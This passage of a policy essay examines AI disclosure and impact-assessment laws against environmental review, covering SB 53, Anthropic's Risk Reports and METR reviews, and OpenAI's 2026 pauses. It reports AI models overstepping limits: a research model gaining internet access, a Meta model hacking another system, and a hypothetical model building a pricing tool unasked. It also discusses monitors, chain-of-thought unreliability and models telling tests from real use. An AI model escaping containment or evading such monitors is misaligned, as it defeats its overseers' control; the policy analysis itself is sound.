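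A badly designed duty could also discourage companies from looking for dangers. Ball and Ramakrishnan make this objection to laws that would apply only once a model shows dangerous properties. A developer could avoid such a law by not looking for those properties, and the public currently depends on developers to look. SB 53 avoids the worst of this problem because its coverage depends on training computation and revenue. Yet a company whose framework forbids release above some level of danger still has a reason not to run a test that might show its model exceeds that level.

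### Selbst's two aims

Selbst, who had proposed algorithmic impact statements for police forces in 2017, later asked what would happen if private companies had to write them. He argues that the harms of AI systems are hard to measure, that the people best able to estimate them work for the companies that build the systems, and that those companies have little reason to share what they know. He thinks impact assessments suit this situation because they aim to make builders consider harm while the design is still easy to change, and to record what the builders chose and why. That record can help courts and regulators now and legislators later.

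The first aim depends on the company's good faith. Only its own staff know enough to do the work, so in practice they decide how much thought goes into it, and a regulator can more easily check that a document exists than that anybody thought hard about it. Selbst draws on research into how companies have absorbed other laws. The sociologist Lauren Edelman found that employers prefer to talk about diversity rather than discrimination because diversity is easier to justify on business grounds. They answer vague legal duties with offices and training courses, which judges come to accept as evidence of compliance even if the workplace is no fairer. Ari Waldman, a law professor, found that companies take data security more seriously than consumers' privacy because security has a clearer effect on profit. Selbst expects companies to treat impact assessments the same way, even if nobody acts in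 bad faith.

An engineer might find that a hiring model rejects more older applicants than a second model that costs more to run. An honest assessment would include that comparison, because the first aim of the assessment is to make the company weigh it. But the comparison would also be especially useful to a rejected applicant's lawyer, so the company's own lawyer may advise the engineer to leave it out. Later engineers may then learn not to run such comparisons.

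Selbst argues that the second aim, learning, can survive some evasion. When a company evades anti-discrimination law, somebody goes without a remedy, but regulators can still learn if enough other companies write honest documents. If a hundred companies build hiring models and forty describe their difficulties candidly, regulators will probably see most of the common problems, and another account would add little. The accounts are useful even when they describe a fix that failed.

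Selbst also hopes that good practice will spread. Some companies do more than the law requires. Pulp mills have spent heavily on reducing smells that no rule covered, and Apple made apps ask its customers' permission before tracking them. Other companies may copy the leaders, and staff carry professional habits from one employer to the next. He admits that nobody knows how common such behaviour is, and that a company could pose as a leader in AI ethics and then fire the heads of its ethics team within months.

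His argument supports asking open questions rather than multiple-choice ones. Canada's questionnaire, as he described it in 2021, had about 60 questions, mostly multiple choice. A department would say whether its system used personal information, whether the data came from several sources and who controlled them. Suppose a department answers "yes" on personal information and "no" on several sources for a biased hiring tool. A regulator would learn almost nothing from these answers about why the tool is biased, because there may have been only one usable dataset, or the others may have been too expensive. An open question would ask the builders to describe their data, explain why they chose it and predict the effects. The answers can also reveal problems that the regulator didn't know to ask about.

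One study that Selbst cites shows what a good answer would contain. Samir Passi and Solon Barocas spent six months with a company that sold sales leads to car dealers. Its data scientists wanted to keep more dealers as customers. They decided that this meant sending each dealer better leads, and then that a better lead was a person who could get financing. That pointed to credit scores, but the company had scores only in overlapping ranges from different suppliers, so they ended up predicting whether a person's score was above or below 500. Each step was a practical response to a difficulty, but together they turned a question about keeping customers into a judgement about people's credit, which tick-boxes about data sources would not have recorded.

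An open-ended question, however, gives a cautious company more room to be vague. Selbst recognizes this and would have legislators specify some minimum outcomes and the kinds of harm a company must consider. Specifying the harms matters because, as Metcalf et al. (2021) argue, people contest what counts as an adequate assessment, and power shapes that contest. Selbst also doubts that full publication is always wise, since companies that fear competitors and critics will write less. Regulators could read the documents in private and publish what they learn, as long as something other than publicity keeps them from getting too close to the industry.

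Supporters of SB 53 defend it mainly by appealing to Selbst's second aim. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, describe its transparency measures as "evidence-generating", and Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* describes a strategy of starting with structured transparency to build an evidence base. But partial compliance is a bigger problem at the frontier than in hiring software. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that the United States has five to ten frontier companies. If one of them writes nothing useful, regulators lose a tenth or more of the evidence, perhaps including the part about the most dangerous system. The missing accounts are unlikely to be random, since the company with the worst results has the most reason to be vague. Some catastrophes also leave little time to learn from the first company's mistakes.

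### The bank and the dentist

Dean Ball, Ramakrishnan's co-author, has long opposed assessment duties for businesses that use AI, but he accepts that they once made sense. In *Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI*, a post on his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he imagines a bank that wants to train a model on its past loans to predict who will repay. The records may reflect old discrimination, since American women could be refused a loan without a male co-signer until 1974. Installing the system will take a lot of time and money anyway, the model does one thing, and regulators already watch the bank closely. A law that makes the bank stop and check adds little burden and might catch a serious mistake.

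Then he imagines a dentist with a small practice who tries out a powerful general-purpose model on invoices and routine forms. Within about fifteen seconds it designs a system that would cut the office's paperwork time by 80 percent. Then, without being asked, it studies the patient records and builds a pricing model that could raise revenue by 11 to 14 percent. Under a law like Colorado's 2024 act, the dentist would probably have to write an impact assessment, because the new prices could affect what patients pay for care. She would have to describe the system's purpose and intended uses before using it, but she needs to use it to learn what it can do and how far to trust it.

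Ball expects businesses under such laws to leave all AI decisions to senior managers, avoid risk, stick to outdated plans and monitor how staff use their computers. He thinks useful technology would spread more slowly as a result. He and Ramakrishnan found an extreme case in HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered in early 2025. It defined a consequential decision so broadly that an employer might have needed an assessment to post a job on social media, because the site's algorithm decides who sees it.

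In an earlier Hyperdimensional post, *On Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Ball compared the idea directly with NEPA. He wrote that environmental reviews treat projects as "presumed guilty" until proven otherwise, and that AI assessments would do the same to software. He also objected to judging an algorithm in isolation rather than asking whether it decides more fairly than the people it replaces. NEPA is a better model on this point than he suggests, because an EIS has to compare the project with doing nothing. An AI assessment could likewise compare a bank's loan model with the bank's loan officers.

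In the comments on Hyperdimensional, a reader of the dentist post said it would be irresponsible to rebuild a business around a system without knowing how it works or whether it is trustworthy. The reader said an impact assessment might be a bad check, but having no required check also seemed bad. Ball sympathised but preferred independent organisations that would evaluate systems and take on some of the risk, as product-testing laboratories and insurers do. Another reader pointed out that employers already have to write policies against discrimination in hiring. Ball asked for an example of a law that required a civil rights assessment before a business could use a particular technology, such as computers in the 1990s, and the reader cited only hiring again.

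The dentist's story is persuasive in large part because it combines invoicing with pricing. Invoicing software doesn't affect anyone's access to care, but a pricing model that learns from patient records raises the same worries as the bank's loan model. Colorado's 2024 act drew roughly this line for small firms. It exempted many deployers with fewer than 50 employees from the assessment, on conditions that included not training the system on their own data. The dentist could probably have automated her invoices without an assessment. She could also have tested the pricing model on last year's records, without changing anyone's bill, and based the assessment on the results.

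Ball is more persuasive about who should do the assessing. Selbst recommends assessments where the person writing them knows more than the public does. A dentist who rents a model from a large company knows no more about it than the public does, and can't find out what data the company used to train it. If thousands of dentists assessed the same model, they would all be guessing. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) supports part of Ball's complaint, finding that existing rules rest on features of older predictive systems that generative AI often lacks. Unlike Ball, though, it still recommends that regulators concentrate on how people use AI and on AI's effects.

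None of this helps a frontier developer much. It trained the model, employs the people who test it and spends hundreds of millions of dollars or more on development, so the cost of a report is trivial. Ball himself makes this distinction. He and Ramakrishnan wrote that "meaningful transparency requirements of some kind seem prudent and warranted" for the largest developers. They left the details open but suggested covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research, which would exclude start-ups as well as dentists.

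American legislators have since moved in the same direction. ArentFox Schiff reports that Colorado dropped its impact assessment duties after critics said they would stifle innovation. Three states now have disclosure laws for frontier developers. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, EPIC objects that Colorado also removed important safety and testing requirements. The old law never took effect, so nobody knows whether its assessments would have caught any discrimination.

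### When AI writes the paperwork

Ball considers whether the dentist in his example could ask the model to write her impact assessment, but he finds this unsatisfactory because she would have to trust the model to assess itself. A plan written by AI might also count as another use of AI that needs an assessment.

Drafting assessments with AI still weakens his argument about cost. If the dentist can get a plausible assessment in a minute, the duty no longer keeps her from using AI. But it also fails to make her think about her patients, which was Selbst's first aim. His second aim suffers too if thousands of businesses submit text from the same few models, since regulators would learn what those models usually write about dental pricing and little about any particular practice. Facts from outside the model, such as the results of a test on real records or a count of patients who complained,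 would still be useful.

NEPA agencies are already trying AI tools. A presidential memorandum of April 2025 told them to make maximum use of technology in environmental reviews, and Beveridge & Diamond's *Using AI in NEPA Analysis and Permitting* describes how AI could help agencies draft documents, analyse data and sort public comments. Faster drafting would not replace fieldwork such as counting the owls in a forest, but it would reduce the burden of an EIS and so give sponsors less reason to shrink a project to avoid one.

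Opponents can use the same tools. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Litigating the Future* (2025) names drafting, public comments and court cases as the slowest parts of the process, and predicts that private parties will gain most from AI while agencies become a "punching bag". In an early case from financial regulation, the crypto industry used generative AI to produce 120,000 public comments, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Navigating Regulatory Risk*. Reading them at one minute each would take an official about 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. Agencies can have AI read them, but former officials warn that courts may overturn decisions made that way, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*.

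A reader of Ball's post feared that opponents would use AI assessments as they have used NEPA, to slow the technology down on purpose, and noted that AI can do little to speed up courts. For now, this fear applies to few AI laws. SB 53, for example, gives critics no way to sue over an assessment, however much legal help they have. If legislators let the public sue, they will have to plan for complaints that cost almost nothing to write with AI. Congress didn't face that problem with NEPA, because for fifty years the cost of lawyers limited the number of suits.

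Free AI-generated criticism could still affect what developers publish. Anyone can already have a model compare each sentence of a company's framework with its later reports, blog posts and executive interviews, and list every contradiction. That would help an understaffed attorney general and make it harder to hide an awkward fact in a long document. It would also give the company's lawyer another reason to avoid specific statements.

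The most awkward case is a developer that uses its own models to help write its risk assessments. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a dangerously misaligned model could compromise other systems if the company used it to update them or to monitor the company's security. Having a model draft the assessment of its own risks, or its successor's, creates a similar weakness. NEPA makes an agency responsible for an EIS that a sponsor wrote, but SB 53 has no equivalent rule for a report that a model wrote.

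## What have AI disclosure duties produced so far?

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, so there are eleven months of results. New York City, Canada and China have required some disclosure about automated decisions for several years, and researchers have counted or read some of what companies and departments disclosed.

### SB 53's first year

Many companies had safety frameworks before SB 53 required them. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, and described most risk management at the time as voluntary. The number of frameworks now online is therefore weak evidence of the law's effect.

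A better test is whether companies changed their promises once a state could fine them for breaking them. Nobody appears to have compared the old and new wording across the industry, but there is some evidence from two companies.

In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with California's frontier AI law. It covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and sabotage by an AI system or loss of control over it. The framework is separate from the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic has published since 2023, which describes capability thresholds and the precautions that go with them. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) explains that the older policy remains voluntary and may go beyond the law or differ from it.

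Under SB 53 the Attorney General can enforce the compliance framework, but probably not a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy. Anthropic can also change the voluntary policy without having to publish a justification within 30 days, and it has already done so. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report. The split may have a benign explanation, since a company might promise more in a document that can't get it fined. But Anthropic wrote the enforceable promises knowing that it could be fined for breaking them.

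The best-known accusation under SB 53 is against OpenAI. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity capability "high" under its own framework. The group read the framework as requiring, at that level, safeguards against the model itself acting deceptively or sabotaging work, and OpenAI had not put those in place before the release. OpenAI replied that it needed them only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that it had not found this ability in its tests. It admitted that the wording was ambiguous and promised to clarify it, but said it was confident that it had complied. The state does not appear to have penalised OpenAI or anybody else under the law.

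The Midas Project could make its case only because OpenAI had published a fairly specific promise and then a rating that could be compared with it. If the framework had promised only "appropriate safeguards", there would have been nothing to argue about. OpenAI's remedy was to clarify the text, presumably to match its own narrower reading. This is only one case, but it fits the prediction that companies will tend to promise less when their promises are binding.

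Other kinds of violation would be harder to spot. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warned before the law took effect that the state would have no systematic way to check compliance, and that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. If a company tests a model for less time than it promised, outsiders will probably learn of it only from an employee. The law protects such employees. *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, explains that a whistleblower who suffers retaliation can sue, and that the company carries the burden of proof once the employee has made an initial showing.

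Early in 2026, California's Office of Emergency Services had not yet released its official system for reporting safety incidents and was offering contact details on its website instead, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. A developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, but the law doesn't define "discover". Large developers also send the office confidential summaries of the risks from using their models in-house, normally every three months. These may be the most informative documents the law has produced, but the public can't read them.

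Early assessments of SB 53 mostly judged its text. In January 2026, Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the law against ten principles of AI governance and concluded that it "merely provides disclosure of intent". Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, said in February that it was too soon to judge its effectiveness, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

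More evidence was available by November. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by thirteen writers led by Scott Singer, called the law a "critical first step" and said California still needs more people able to evaluate models, better information about serious incidents, and a plan for AI that automates AI research. It also treated the proper level of detail in a framework as an open question. Until California settles it, companies decide how much detail to give. Singer and one of his co-writers had defended the law's transparency measures when it passed. One of the report's writers now works at Anthropic, and one of its advisers, Dean Ball, works at OpenAI.

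SB 53 has therefore given outsiders some text to hold a company to, but there is no known case in which its paperwork changed a release. Assessments that no law required have changed releases. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because pre-release tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This resembles a mitigated finding under NEPA. They also warn that such tests are becoming less reliable, because models can more often distinguish a test from real use.

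### Anthropic's Risk Report and its reviewers

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report contains far more than SB 53 requires. The company writes these reports under its voluntary policy, and this one, its second, covers February to July 2026 in 186 pages. It rates four kinds of catastrophic risk. Two of the ratings worsened, though neither rose above "low". According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the document, the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings went from "very low" to "low". The rating for known chemical and biological weapons also worsened, because Anthropic had found a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous uses.

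In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi wrote that he had been sceptical of these reports but had changed his mind. He said Anthropic was revealing new and sometimes alarming information that it "did not have to disclose". He assumed that the company wasn't leaving out the worst of it, but outsiders can't check that from the public version.

The people best placed to check it are at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models. Anthropic invited METR to review its reports, on terms that varied between reviews.

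In May, METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk. METR released both its original review and an updated one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public text. This exchange is the closest AI equivalent to the step between a draft and a final EIS, and METR's review seems to have improved the report.

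The second review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), used only Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes and kept its conclusions. The veto still matters because the public would probably never have heard of a review that Anthropic blocked. Anthropic also asked Claude, whose model family was under assessment, to review the same risk assessment, and included a short section on the result in the report.

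METR had much better access for its third review. For about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, it interviewed staff and studied internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, to find out how much Anthropic's AI was speeding up the company's own research. This matters for safety because a company that improves its models faster has less time to check each one before using it to build the next.

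Anthropic had set itself a threshold for this risk, which was AI speeding up research enough to make two years of progress in one. In the podcast transcript *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez says the company planned to have much stronger security and internal monitoring in place by then. The public version of the August report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2".

The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate of the acceleration was just below a factor of two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". When METR worked through the private figures, one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

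The public statement that the speed-up was less than 2 was true, since the figure was 1.97, but readers could equally have imagined 1.2. Ryan Greenblatt, who researches these risks, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Ajeya Cotra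 of METR went further, saying the threshold looked already crossed.

METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the increase to AI. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade, and METR's staff did not all agree on it. METR also acknowledged that Anthropic's earlier progress might have been faster than the records suggest, which would make the recent increase look larger than it was.

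### What the redactions left for outsiders

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's work, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the missing material. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what had been redacted. Much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so readers must trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

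Anthropic said it had removed material "that could accelerate other AI developers". In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap and worsen the risk that METR was worried about. That is a serious argument, and NEPA has no real equivalent, since describing the deer on Sandy Butte would not help anyone harm deer elsewhere. But the argument is also convenient for Anthropic, because the same facts are commercially valuable, as McCandlish acknowledged.

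The redactions shifted the public debate to the test scores, which critics could examine. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that one model, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that, he estimated a speed-up of about 1.4 instead of 2. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion and were the only part Anthropic hadn't redacted. Rodriguez, who describes this exchange, adds that the economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check the result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and ended up convinced.

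According to thezvi, the scores of Anthropic's released models could be read as a single jump at Mythos with no change in the underlying pace. The scores of its unreleased models rule out that reading, and outsiders could not have known those scores unless Anthropic had shared them.

Critics of the Mineral King ski resort redid the arithmetic behind the project and found something the public had missed. METR did the same with Anthropic's arithmetic, but it needed an invitation and figures that Anthropic hadn't published, and SB 53 gives nobody a right to either.

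When Rodriguez wrote, Anthropic had said only that it was evaluating the implications. On 10 November, five days after METR published, the company said that it had met its threshold, in a filing for its stock market listing rather than in an SB 53 document. It cited its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. METR may have influenced the statement, but McCandlish had already said on 5 November that Anthropic would soon report where it stood against its policy. The review clearly informed outsiders, but there is no evidence yet that it changed how Anthropic builds or uses its models.

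### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI stopped work over a safety problem twice in 2026. The first pause followed the July hack of Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, while the company strengthened its research environments and widened its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer. OpenAI also stopped running frontier models on research computers in tasks where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restored the work piece by piece. It wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

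The new rules gave staff less discretion. Automated monitors should alert the safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If those teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the run, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The monitors rely partly on a model's written reasoning, which research has found doesn't always accurately describe the model's goals.

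The second pause came a month later, when a research model gained limited access to the internet and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company said that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also said that its models must pass one review before moving from research to use by staff and another before release.

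There is little sign that any disclosure law influenced these decisions. State officials said the Hugging Face hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, and the law does not require a developer to stop training after an escape. Two weeks without frontier training probably cost OpenAI far more than SB 53's largest fine. OpenAI said it paused in August because its monitoring, alignment and security needed to keep ahead of its models.

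SB 53 could have had an indirect effect. Since 2025, OpenAI's framework has called for halting development at the highest level of danger until adequate safeguards exist, and SB 53 makes such a commitment a legal duty. But there is no sign that OpenAI paused because it feared a penalty.

Voluntary disclosure may have added to the pressure. By 10 August, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed security incidents involving their models, and members of Congress were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Outside evaluators can also create risks. In Meta's case, an independent testing company misconfigured the test, which let an unfinished model reach the internet and hack somebody else's system.

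OpenAI had an accident, decided what to do and then told the public, which is the reverse of the order NEPA intends. Outsiders learned a good deal, but too late to influence the first decision.

### New York City's missing audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotion. They must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias each year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates about the tool. The audit reports an impact ratio for each group by race and sex. The ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool passes 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.75.

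US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.25 and keep using the tool. A rejected applicant might use the figure in a discrimination case under other laws.

Few employers published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as job applicants would. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, from about 5 and 3 percent of the employers, respectively.

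These figures don't show how often employers break the law, because it covers only tools that substantially help or replace human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with no audit online may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool isn't covered, or may be ignoring the law. Outsiders can't tell which, and Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for this situation. SB 53's computation threshold creates the same uncertainty about missing reports.

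Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. Vendors may have fixed their tools before the audit, which would be a success for the law. Employers with bad results may instead have stopped using the tool or decided they didn't have to publish. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and applicants would have benefited only if the tools were fixed or dropped.

The city did little to find out. The New York State Comptroller reported in a December 2025 audit that the city department in charge had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. Applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they haven't been told about, and the city's hotline misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls on the subject. The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.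 The law has therefore left most applicants uninformed, and any effect on employers' decisions is unproven.

### What Canada's and China's forms reveal

Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert argue in *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) that AI documentation has inherited the EIS's limitations without its strengths. They stress that agencies used EISs to justify projects, a claim they base on Friesema and Culhane's work from the 1970s. That claim looks too harsh given later evidence that projects change during review.

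Their claims about public comments are better supported. In a 1977 EIS on storing oil in a Texas salt dome, the comments and the agency's replies took up fifteen pages. For one project in 2020, the Army Corps reported about 59,000 comments. SB 53 and New York City's law have no comment stage.

Mehta and colleagues examined a completed Canadian assessment of a federal tool that reads and assesses employee reviews. Many questions allowed only a yes or no answer, including "Are the stakes of the decision very high?" The form covered the general type of training data and whether the department had a documented process for unexpected effects, but not the design choices that might cause those effects. Mehta and colleagues suspected that the assessment might be mostly a rubber stamp.

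A sample of one can't establish that. They also give little weight to the score, which determines the safeguards. This ties the assessment to the outcome more closely than SB 53 or New York City's law does, but it also gives the department a reason to answer "no" to the question about stakes.

Many automated tools used by Canadian government have no published assessment. By April 2024 Joanna Redden of Western University had compiled a register of 303 tools, nearly all of them federal, from news reports, parliamentary documents and access-to-information requests. The federal government had published assessments for only a small fraction of that number. As in New York, the gap doesn't prove that departments broke the rules, because the directive covers only systems that make or support administrative decisions and exempts older ones. No study has measured how often a score made a department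 add a safeguard it hadn't already planned, so the effect on decisions is unknown.

China's algorithm filing form uses the kind of open-ended questions that Selbst recommended. Since 2022, companies have had to file certain algorithms with the internet regulator and give short written answers describing the algorithms' risks, safeguards and a security self-assessment. Mehta and colleagues link the system to protests by food delivery workers, whose apps had set them punishing schedules. The regulator's first public list, in August 2022, named 30 algorithms from companies such as Alibaba and Tencent.

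The answers that outsiders can read are vague. Matt Sheehan and Sharon Du of the Carnegie Endowment studied a partly published filing on the "hot search" list of Weibo, a social media site. They concluded, according to Mehta and colleagues, that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed the filing's contents. Open-ended questions therefore don't guarantee informative answers, though the regulator may have received much more than it published. Outsiders also can't tell whether the filing process changed the algorithm.

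Another weakness of both forms is that they describe a system at one moment. The same is true of model cards, the short documents that many developers publish about a model's intended uses and test results. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers use such documents unevenly and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse a system. Mehta and colleagues add that separate cards for each part of a system can miss how the parts interact. Their example is BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot whose behaviour depended on the combination of several models and safety filters trained partly on user feedback.

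In a proposed format called Reward Reports, designers record what they expect a system to do, compare this with what it does after release, and log every change. Its proponents admit that it doesn't track performance on fixed measures over time. Among frontier developers, Anthropic has come closest to the idea with its Risk Reports, because each one revisits the ratings in the last. The August report, for instance, disclosed the classifier gap. A report written only at release can't include failures discovered later.

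## What safety standards could be attached to an AI risk assessment?

Apart from Canada's questionnaire, almost none of these AI documents requires anyone to make a system safer. Legislators who want that must add a rule about outcomes, and they have tried or proposed five main kinds. From roughly least to most strict, a developer might have to adopt whatever safeguards are feasible, judge the remaining risk acceptable, withhold any model that poses an unreasonable risk, stay under a numerical limit, or get government approval before release.

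### Feasible safeguards

Two states copied NEPA in the 1970s and added a duty to reduce harm. The California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA), signed in 1970, covers state and local agencies and, since a 1972 California Supreme Court ruling, private projects that need a public permit. An agency studies a project's significant effects in a public report, much as under NEPA, but it may not approve the project as proposed if a feasible alternative or safeguard would substantially reduce those effects. A measure is feasible under the statute if it can succeed within a reasonable time, given economic, environmental, social and technological factors.

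For each significant effect, the agency must find, with evidence, that it has required changes that reduce the harm, that the changes are another agency's responsibility, or that they are infeasible. Since 1989 it has also had to adopt a programme for checking that the promised measures are carried out, which NEPA doesn't require. If significant harm remains, the agency can still approve the project by adopting a "statement of overriding considerations", a written explanation of why the benefits outweigh the remaining harm.

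CEQA therefore sets no upper limit on harm. A California county could lawfully approve houses around a ski resort even if they would wipe out a herd of deer, but it would first have to adopt any feasible zoning rules and conservation easements. *Robertson* requires an agency only to discuss such measures.

California's courts have kept agencies from using the escape clause too early. When California State University planned to expand its Monterey Bay campus to 25,000 students, its trustees said they had no legal power to pay for better roads and fire protection off campus, and that the benefits of the expansion outweighed the harm. In *City of Marina v. Board of Trustees* (2006), the state's Supreme Court held that the trustees were wrong about their powers, and that an agency can't cite a project's benefits to excuse harm it could feasibly reduce.

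Proving infeasibility can take years and leave the outcome unchanged. In 2004 the town of Woodside let Apple co-founder Steve Jobs demolish his 1920s mansion on the ground that restoring it would cost too much. An appeals court overturned the permit in 2007 because nobody had supplied the cost of his planned new house for comparison. Jobs then supplied the figures, the town approved the demolition again, and the mansion was torn down in 2011.

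CEQA has drawn the same complaints about lawsuits as NEPA, and the same dispute over how common they are. *In the Name of the Environment* (2015), by lawyers at Holland & Knight, found that most suits over building projects from 2010 to 2012 concerned developed areas, where environmentalists generally favor building. A 2016 study by BAE Urban Economics for the Rose Foundation, an environmental charity, counted about 195 suits a year, or 0.7 percent of projects reviewed. Even rare suits can have odd results. In 2023 an appeals court held that the University of California should have studied the noise of student parties before building housing in Berkeley, and the legislature changed the law within months.

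In June 2025 the legislature went much further and exempted most new housing on urban sites of up to 20 acres, along with health clinics, child care centres and some factories. Exempt projects avoid both the study and the duty to reduce harm, because California made the duty depend on the study. An AI law built the same way would have the same weakness, since the developer of a model below the computation threshold for an assessment would also have no duty to adopt safeguards.

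New York's 1975 State Environmental Quality Review Act (SEQRA) requires agencies to minimise or avoid environmental harm "to the maximum extent practicable", consistent with social and economic considerations. In a 1986 case about the redevelopment of Times Square, the state's highest court called this duty more substantive than NEPA's. But it also said that judges should check only whether the agency took a hard look and explained its decision, so an agency that writes careful findings will usually win.

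A feasibility duty would be the easiest of the five standards to measure for AI, because nobody would have to estimate the total risk. Suppose an assessment finds that a model answers dangerous biology questions, and that screening software would block nine in ten of them and add 2 percent to running costs. The developer would have to install the software or prove that it couldn't. In September 2026 US senators were negotiating a similar duty, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*. Developers would have to show that they were taking reasonable precautions, and the commerce secretary could ask for evidence and send government auditors to test the products. Reuters couldn't determine what would count as "reasonable".

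A company could falsely claim that an inconvenient safeguard is infeasible, but that is hard to sustain when a competitor already uses it. The more serious problem is that all the feasible safeguards together may not be enough. If nobody knows how to stop a model from helping weapon makers, a developer could comply fully and still release a very dangerous product. A duty to adopt every feasible safeguard therefore also needs a limit on the remaining risk.

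### Acceptable remaining risk

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act limits the risk from high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or lending. The developer must identify the foreseeable risks, reduce them by design as far as is technically feasible, add controls for those it can't remove, and tell users about the rest. The remaining risk from each hazard, and from the whole system, must be "judged to be acceptable". A system that fails this test can't lawfully go on sale in the EU. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) quotes the rule as one of the few in AI law that come close to a limit on risk.

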